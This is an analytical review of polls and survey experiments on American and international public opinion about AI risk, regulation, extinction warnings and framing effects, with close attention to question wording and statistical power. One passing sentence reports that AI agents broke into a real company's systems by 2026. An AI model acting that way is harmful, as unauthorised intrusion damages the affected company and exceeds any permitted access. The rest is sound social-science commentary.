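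General concern has barely changed for three years. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in summer 2023. In June 2026, it was again 52%, while 9% were more excited.

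People also worry more about other people using AI than about AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous agents. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A voter who fears scammers using AI counts as worried about AI but may have no view on whether humans could lose control of it.

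Many of the same people expect benefits. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of adults expected AI to help medical research and 16% expected it to do harm there. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that is optimistic about technology, found less gloomy opinions. Its *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters thought AI would be more helpful in future and 39% thought it would be more harmful. When Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, 34% chose more good and 53% chose more harm.

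Outside the United States, pollsters rarely use the same questions, but support for regulation is widespread. In *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026) report that 69% of Canadians wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people and 6% wanted looser ones. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". Average agreement was highest in China, the UK and the US, a little lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest but still substantial in South Africa and India. According to AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), citizens in six countries were much less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments.

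### Why concern does not become priority

The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, 6% put AI among their top two issues, and only about 2% did both. Among those who thought extinction likely, about 7% (2 in 27) put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% to 6% (4 in 73) of other voters. The published percentages are too rounded to show whether this small difference is real.

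Believing that AI will probably end humanity therefore seems to have had almost no connection with ranking it as a top political issue. Even if the belief did affect the ranking, persuading another 10% of all voters that extinction was likely would raise the share who ranked AI among their top two issues by about 0.2 percentage points.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger of AI stays theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He points out that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. He also compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right. The automation result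 supports Jain's view less than it seems to, because most voters work in neither industry and must have heard about these jobs from others.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Some voters may think extinction is likely but not expect it until the next century. People can also choose "likely" in a survey without consequence, and some may not have thought about the question before or since. Others may see no point in ranking a problem highly if they think politicians won't solve it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of Americans had this doubt about government policy in May.

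A poll question can also make an issue look like a priority without asking people to choose between issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, but voters could have said the same about every other problem in the country. In Chapman University's April survey of 1,221 Americans, 51.9% feared that AI would harm politics, which put that fear third on the university's list, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. The researchers ordered the list by how many people had each fear, so it doesn't show how people would rank their own fears.

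Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and in October 21% included AI, up from 7% in December 2025. That put AI level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). The 21% isn't comparable with The Argument's 6%, because The Argument let people choose only two issues, which left less room for lesser concerns. If the people who chose AI in Navigator's poll were equally likely to rank it anywhere from first to fifth, about 8% of the public would have it in their top two.

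### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) advocates government action against extreme AI risks, and large majorities for oversight help its case with legislators. It gave its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters a title that suits that purpose, *The AI Safety Majority*. The survey is still useful evidence on question wording, because AIPI asked about oversight in eight ways and published the full questions.

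| Question | For oversight | Against, or chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards? | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
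| Support or oppose a formal review before release? | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |

Voters were judging different policies, so wording alone does not explain the difference between 59% and 78%. Formal review comes closest to a fair comparison. 68% of voters chose it over a light-touch approach and 65% backed it in a support-or-oppose question, so the format made little difference.

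Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. When voters had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% did. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure that helps their case. AIPI found the same pattern with data centres. 57% preferred banning a data centre from their area to having one with no AI rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the centre came with safety and worker protections.

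The 78% in favour of mandatory standards also depends on the weak alternative respondents were offered. The "no regulation" option made users alone responsible for illegal activity, whereas many critics of new laws want companies to follow voluntary standards. When AIPI offered voluntary review instead, the lead for oversight fell from 70 points to 43. That is still a large lead, and it is a better guide to how the public might divide in a real debate.

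Similar contrasts can appear between surveys by different pollsters. In Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI and 8% said "too much". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. It is easier to worry that future regulation will go too far than to say the government has already regulated too much when it has done little.

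Questions about halting AI vary just as much. When Quinnipiac offered four statements about what companies should do, 30% of respondents said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Only a very small share wanted a complete stop in the CBS poll. Quinnipiac's figure is probably much higher partly because its option was to stop only until safety could be evaluated.

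### Easy agreement and missing costs

The highest percentages in AIPI's survey came from agree-or-disagree statements. Of the voters surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that loss of control is a serious risk and Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

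Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit known as acquiescence bias. In a 1999 Pew survey, 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace. When Pew offered other respondents a choice between military strength and good diplomacy, 33% chose military strength. All three of AIPI's statements favoured control, so any acquiescence bias would have inflated support. A fairer test would give half the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build such systems without first proving they can control them.

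The statement about Congress is also flawed because it combines two claims. A voter who thinks the risk is small but sees no harm in a congressional inquiry cannot answer it accurately. The off-switch statement left out how the switch would work and who could use it. AIPI notes that researchers still consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem, so voters were approving a goal that engineers may not yet know how to achieve.

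AIPI also drew its sample from people who had signed up online to take surveys. Pew reported in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in such polls gave bogus answers, and that these tended to be positive whatever the question. AIPI gives less weight to people who fail attention checks, and in 2023 it had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. But YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the repeat could not rule out errors that both panels share.

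The answers by age give some reason for caution about AIPI's survey, in which 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Annenberg and the ABC poll, which both used panels recruited at random, found more pessimism among the young. In Annenberg's, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. The surveys asked different questions, so poor-quality answers from young volunteers are only one possible reason for the difference.

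Few pollsters mention a rule's drawbacks when they ask whether people support it. Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and 55% told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing it would be a good thing, so for them a slower pace is a benefit. To test whether they would accept a real drawback, a pollster could ask whether they would still want the standards if these delayed a new cancer drug by two years or made their employer lose business to a Chinese rival.

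### When people have to trade one aim for another

Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73% to 23%. Yet most people in the CBS poll thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. People can want both when a poll doesn't make them choose, and legislators can cite whichever result supports their position.

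In a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people read a balanced account of the benefits and risks, then chose between two imaginary proposals at a time for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. A computer assigned these features at random, so the researchers could work out how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a proposal.

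Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised the chance that respondents chose a proposal by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. The choice between government and companies, or between national and international rules, mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred safety when they had to weigh it against other features, but they also chose many proposals that put innovation first. The 12-point gap isn't directly comparable to the 50-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because someone who dislikes both proposals in a conjoint pair must still pick one, which pulls the results towards 50%.

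The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, more modest in India, and too weak to distinguish from chance in China. People who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, cared more about safety. People with high incomes, degrees and senior jobs cared less, which could matter if legislators listen to them most. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the middle of the scale, so support for regulation did not depend on one particular design.

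Still, "innovation" and "safety" are abstract goals, and nobody in the experiment had to give up money, a job or a medical treatment. The proposals also did not cover loss of control over frontier models. The results suggest that people hold fairly consistent preferences about regulating AI in general, but they don't show how much people would give up to reduce the risks that most worry safety campaigners.

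Opinions can also be less settled than steady totals suggest. Annenberg surveyed the same 1,241 people in early spring and again in summer. The share expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. Some people had changed their minds, and others had probably answered carelessly in one of the surveys.

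### Where the parties differ

On AIPI's main safety questions, Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than six points. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation, but that the parties differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries. According to CBS, opinions about AI did not closely follow party or age.

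Democrats and Republicans differ more on how serious or urgent the danger is. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI risks very serious in September.

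Party loyalty may explain part of this. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", so a Republican who calls the danger grave is contradicting the party's leader. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said yes, but Republicans were also judging their own president's record. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said the pace of AI was too fast, a gap of only five points. Different pollsters ran the June and September surveys, so comparing them can't establish that the parties moved apart over the summer.

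Most Republicans still favour more regulation. Navigator put their support at 61%, compared with 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents. A Republican legislator who backs a safety law may therefore face little opposition from the party's voters, though these polls don't measure how strongly voters feel.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each received 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. Independent experts cannot write binding rules, so Congress would have to decide who appoints them and what power they have. Those decisions could reduce public trust in them.

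Trust in the people in charge of AI is low. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 39% trusted neither, 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans.

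Distrust of companies and distrust of government may have opposite effects on policy support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI down and banning some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support these policies. Support for a law could therefore rise after a scandal at an AI company and fall after one at the regulator. This is a guess, because a survey taken at one time can't show which attitude came first.

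Americans are also unsure which level of government should act. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states and 33% didn't know. But only 16% of voters AIPI polled would stop states from regulating AI, and half would let states act until Congress passes a law. A preference for federal leadership is thus weak evidence of support for a federal ban on state laws. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

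### Why some people rejected the extinction warning

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorises their reasons.

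The most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not yet a threat. About 9% thought that AI would always remain under human control, and the same share mentioned its benefits. Some gave more than one reason. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction, which is some evidence against the worry that films have kept the public from taking it seriously.

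The most common objection was that AI was not as bad as nuclear war or a pandemic, though some of the people who raised it still wanted AI monitored or regulated. The statement's comparison to these threats was meant to convey how serious the danger was, but it probably encouraged this objection. Younger people were more likely than older ones to put other problems first (43% versus 28%), and climate change came up often.

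Later polls suggest that competing priorities are still the main obstacle, although AI has risen up Navigator's list. The competing issues look different now because Navigator's respondents chose from a list of domestic issues, and they put inflation, jobs and health care ahead of AI. People can rank those issues higher while accepting every factual claim that safety campaigners make, so more evidence of danger may not change their priorities.

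Disbelief also remains common, since only 27% of voters think extinction is likely and only 33% of adults see a high risk of it. The 2023 survey did not ask about likelihood in the same way, so these figures cannot show whether disbelief has declined. Disbelief need not prevent support for policy, though, because twice as many people want more regulation as see a high risk of extinction.

The "not yet" objection is the hardest to track over time. One respondent in 2023 doubted the danger because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down text messages. That argument would be harder to make in 2026, when AI agents had broken into a real company's systems and most Americans thought the technology was moving too fast. But Quinnipiac asked about *future* AI systems, so a person could be very concerned and still think the danger was decades away. Pollsters would need to ask people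 when they expect a serious threat, or repeat the 2023 question and let people explain their answers in their own words.

Another respondent in 2023 wondered why nobody could just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI. Three years later, 86% of voters polled by AIPI agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Some may have learned that shutting down an AI could be difficult, while others may have assumed a switch already exists and seen no reason to object.

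## Randomised experiments on framing AI risk

A survey experiment can test whether learning that an AI might be hard to shut down changes voters' other views, which a poll cannot do. Such experiments on AI have used texts ranging from one sentence to eight pages. Warnings usually raise concern for at least a few minutes, but their effect on policy support is often smaller. Few researchers have checked whether the effects last or lead anyone to act.

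### How random assignment isolates the effect of a text

People who have read a book about AI catastrophe are probably more worried than people who haven't, but many of them chose the book because they were already worried. In a survey experiment, researchers assign the readings at random, so each group should contain about the same share of worriers, optimists and people who skim. If 50% of people who read nothing support a pause in AI development, and 53% of those who read a warning do, the best estimate of the warning's effect is three percentage points.

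Chance alone can easily produce a gap that small. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if one at least as large would appear less than 5% of the time when the text has no effect. They also try to recruit enough people to have a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting an effect that is real. That chance is the experiment's power. When about half of the control group says yes, each group needs roughly

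*n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people, where *d* is the difference to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

An experiment with one text and a control group needs about 8,720 people to detect a three-percentage-point difference reliably. Answers on a scale carry more information than a yes or no, so researchers who use scales can use somewhat smaller groups. A small experiment will miss most modest effects and tend to exaggerate those it finds, because only unusually large results reach statistical significance.

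### Warnings of extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these tests of extinction warnings, three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Of these, 1,500 were British and the rest American. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read five headlines with their opening lines, all about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

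After the extinction headlines, people rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about the change we would see if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change their rating. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31 points, but this was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With a 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four significant results on average even if the headlines had no effect.

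The capability question was also ambiguous because it combined how likely AI was to cause each harm with how likely it was to be capable of causing it, and a person can think AI is capable of something it will never do. The researchers therefore added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read. Extinction messages came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, but the existential-risk headlines in this experiment did change beliefs about existential risk.

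A master's student at Oxford tested three whole articles on 1,200 Americans, with about 300 people reading each article and about 300 in a control group. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 11 percentage points.

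The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance.

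The student suggested that hope helped because the article made regulation seem more likely to work. That would fit the research on fear appeals, which work better when they tell people what to do about the danger. But the computer assigned only the articles, so readers who felt more afraid, or who came to believe in regulation, may have differed from other readers before they began. The study also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. The student warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

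Longer reading may change some beliefs about catastrophe without changing others. In Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on safety testing was strong, since the data were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. There was no clear evidence on whether beliefs about loss of control changed. The questions on that topic were different before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change.

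That study mainly set out to test the common complaint that words such as "think" and "decide" make AI systems seem more human and more powerful than they are. Hou and colleagues gave 718 other people descriptions of chatbots or recommendation systems, some with human-like wording and some without. The wording made little or no difference to most of their views. Writers may still have good reasons to avoid such words, but the study gives little sign that replacing them would quickly calm or alarm readers.

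### The objection that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some people who study bias, surveillance and misinformation think warnings of extinction do harm even when sincere. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. They argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race for powerful AI, attracts investment, and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate over regulation. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, points out that some of those sounding the alarm have invested heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that a company can use worries about the future to look responsible while neglecting the harm it causes now.

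Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the objection as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype and investment
- a dominant role in policy debates for executives who want to regulate themselves
- public discussion that AI companies steer towards future risks
- legislative proposals that concentrate on future AI

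The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true.

The philosophers doubt that existential warnings caused the investment boom. They think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that it also explains why the warnings multiplied. Investment could also pay for work on present and future harms. Executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists. These replies weaken the argument but don't disprove it, since a lack of evidence that warnings help AI companies does not show that they don't. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.

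Hoes and Gilardi tested a narrower version of the objection, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about immediate harms. In their first experiment, the extinction headlines instead raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points out of five. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.12 points, which was not significant after correction.

The second experiment provides the strongest evidence for the objection. People who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but they also rated those harms as somewhat more likely. Neither result was significant after correction, though the first fell just short. When the researchers repeated the impact question in the larger third experiment, the average rose by 0.11 points. The figures they report imply a 95% range from about −0.2 to 0.4,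 which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. If a few headlines about extinction distract readers from present harms, the effect is probably small.

That result does not show how institutions divide their money and attention. Respondents can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to cut spending on one risk to spend more on another. Suppose the trustees of a foundation with $10 million become more worried about extinction and no less worried about biased hiring software. If they move $3 million from research on bias to research on loss of control, the warnings will have reduced funding for work on a present harm without reducing concern about it. Warnings can also displace present harms from legislative hearings and newspaper front pages in this way.

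The warnings could also bring in donors who would otherwise have given nothing to either cause, or lead to a general AI regulator that deals with both. Testing this would require comparing grants, hearings, news coverage and enforcement before and after a surge of warnings. ChatGPT's release would complicate the comparison because it increased interest in every AI risk at about the same time.

### Everyday harms and benefits

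In May 2024, American researchers gave people a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered subjects such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. The researchers analysed 829 people who read about benefits, 877 who read about risks, and 1,330 who read only a definition of AI. All three groups answered questions on seven-point scales.

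The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on everyday life by 0.80 points, while the one on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks also reduced support for further AI development by 0.67 points. It changed how important people thought federal regulation was by only 0.21 points, and the article on benefits had no significant effect on this. Views of regulation may have moved less because many people already thought it was important.

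The larger effects may have come partly from people repeating what they had just read, since the questions covered the same subjects as the articles. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read, so it may have kept more careless respondents. An attention check reduced this problem but could not guarantee that the groups remained comparable.

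Very short messages seem to have less effect. In an earlier American experiment, some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brought many dangers and could spell the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among those who read it and 58% among those who did not. Reliably detecting this three-point difference takes about 4,360 people per group.

Some early work on messages concerned AI bias. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three waves of experiments with 7,867 US adults, which began in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and ended in March 2023. Participants read, for example, that AI "amplifies" prejudice in its data, or that society has a duty to use AI fairly. They then answered questions about bias and about policies such as independent audits of training data. The second wave tested 12 texts and a control condition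 on 2,931 people, which left only about 225 in each group and made the estimated effect of each text less precise.

The institute, which advises campaigners on communication, recommends explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public, rather than telling stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. That advice may be useful for discussing bias, but none of the three waves tested a message about losing control of AI.

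The largest of the experiments on everyday effects also concerned the economy rather than safety. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read nothing. The others read three paragraphs about automation and AI by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

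The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, had people write down their reasons, and offered them a choice of three petitions to sign. The table gives the difference from the control group in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
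| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to act. The pessimistic statement raised that share, but it did not raise support for redistribution or regulation of technology companies much more than the optimistic one did. The difference was larger for taxing robots, which people who had read the pessimistic statement favoured more than those who had read the optimistic one.

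The statements also narrowed some differences between people. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mainly among people who started out optimistic, while the optimistic statement lowered it among those who started out pessimistic. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this gives parties little reason to campaign on AI, because parties look for issues that divide voters.

### Counterarguments and competing messages

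People who hear a warning about AI in public debate will often hear a reply to it. An informal test by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that a reply can reverse a warning's effect. The group's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small surveys of Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument for taking the risk seriously, and estimated the probability again.

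In the first survey, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. In the main survey of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

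Neither result is conclusive. If everyone whose response changed in the main survey had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. For the first survey, the figure is only about 1%. But the surveys were separate and did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments, so other differences between them could account for part of the reversal.

AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the 11, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This suggests that people who call an argument compelling may not have been persuaded by it, or may not have read it closely, so any study that relies on such ratings calls for caution.

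The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the results suggested this was because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe. Participants' initial estimates had averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who had guessed 20% could reasonably find the experts' 5% reassuring, though it might alarm someone who had never considered the danger.

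More rigorous research on other subjects supports the idea that competing messages weaken each other. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) gave people arguments about limits on urban growth and about a hate group's right to hold a rally. Strong arguments changed opinions when people heard one side, but equally strong arguments from both sides largely cancelled each other out. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) found that news articles about climate science made Americans' beliefs more accurate, but that sceptical opinion articles could later undo this improvement.

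Battiston and colleagues tested a balanced statement about AI that described benefits as well as harms. It raised demand for intervention by 4 points, more than half the effect of the pessimistic statement. This is some evidence that a warning about AI can keep part of its effect when people also hear about benefits. A reply saying the warning is wrong would be a harder test, and the balanced statement also included a promise to protect workers, which may have contributed to the effect.

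### A public talk at Harvard

A talk lasts longer than a survey text and lets the audience ask questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

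Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges and the median answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to the next. Fifty-four of the 89 chose the same range both times.

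| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less beforehand changed their views more, which is plausible, since more of what they heard was new to them. The fall among experts came from two people and could easily be due to chance.

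The survey had no control group, and the people in the room had chosen to attend. Even before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of those present are missing from the matched results, and those who stayed to answer the second survey may have liked the talk more than those who didn't. An hour is too short for outside news to explain the change, so the event probably influenced some answers. But people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

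Such pressure seems to be a smaller problem in online experiments. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) told some survey participants what the researchers expected to find, and offered some of them money to answer that way. Knowing the hypothesis generally did not make people's answers fit it better.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. In a stronger study, researchers could allocate seats at a talk by lottery and survey winners and losers a month later. That would show whether the talk changed people's views for longer than the evening, though only among people who wanted to attend.

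### From opinions to signatures

Battiston and colleagues came closest to measuring mobilisation. Almost 43% of their participants said they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org. At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to the petition they had chosen, but only about 3% of the sample signed.

Some of that loss was due to the design. The polling company would not allow the link next to the question, so people had to finish the survey and then visit another site. Signing also meant attaching their names to the petition. But joining a campaign usually takes at least that much effort, so the signatures are probably a better guide to mobilisation than the stated intentions.

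The paper's title includes the phrase "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential", which is broader than the evidence for it. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's stated willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a campaigner's warning, had no significant effect. The researchers could not link individual signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement changed the number who actually signed. With about 3,300 people in the control group and 2,800 in the optimistic group, a simple comparison had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a real three-point difference.

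Research on other kinds of behaviour also suggests that behaviour changes less than intentions do. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments, most of them about health, in which researchers had changed people's intentions. Intentions changed by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour by 0.36. The AI experiments changed attitudes by less than these experiments changed intentions, so any effect on letters, donations or votes could be too small for a study of a few thousand people to detect.

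### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months after their experiment and no longer found any difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US presidency and the German government had fallen, so people had many other things to think about.

The follow-up was too small to show that the effects had vanished. If the 2,991 people were divided evenly, each group had about 750 members. A comparison between two groups of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the original 6.7-point effect if it persisted in full, but less than a 30% chance if only half of it remained. The result is evidence against a large lasting effect, but a modest one is still possible.

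In studies of political persuasion, some effects last much longer than others. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomise where and when about $2 million of advertising would run. The television advertisements clearly raised his support, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. Longer arguments can have more lasting effects. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) had people read newspaper opinion articles and still found a substantial effect a month later.

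The effects of conversation may last longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) sent canvassers in Miami to talk with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to recall times when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice fell, and the reduction was still measurable three months later. It isn't clear that the method would work for AI, because few voters have had an experience that resembles losing control of a machine.

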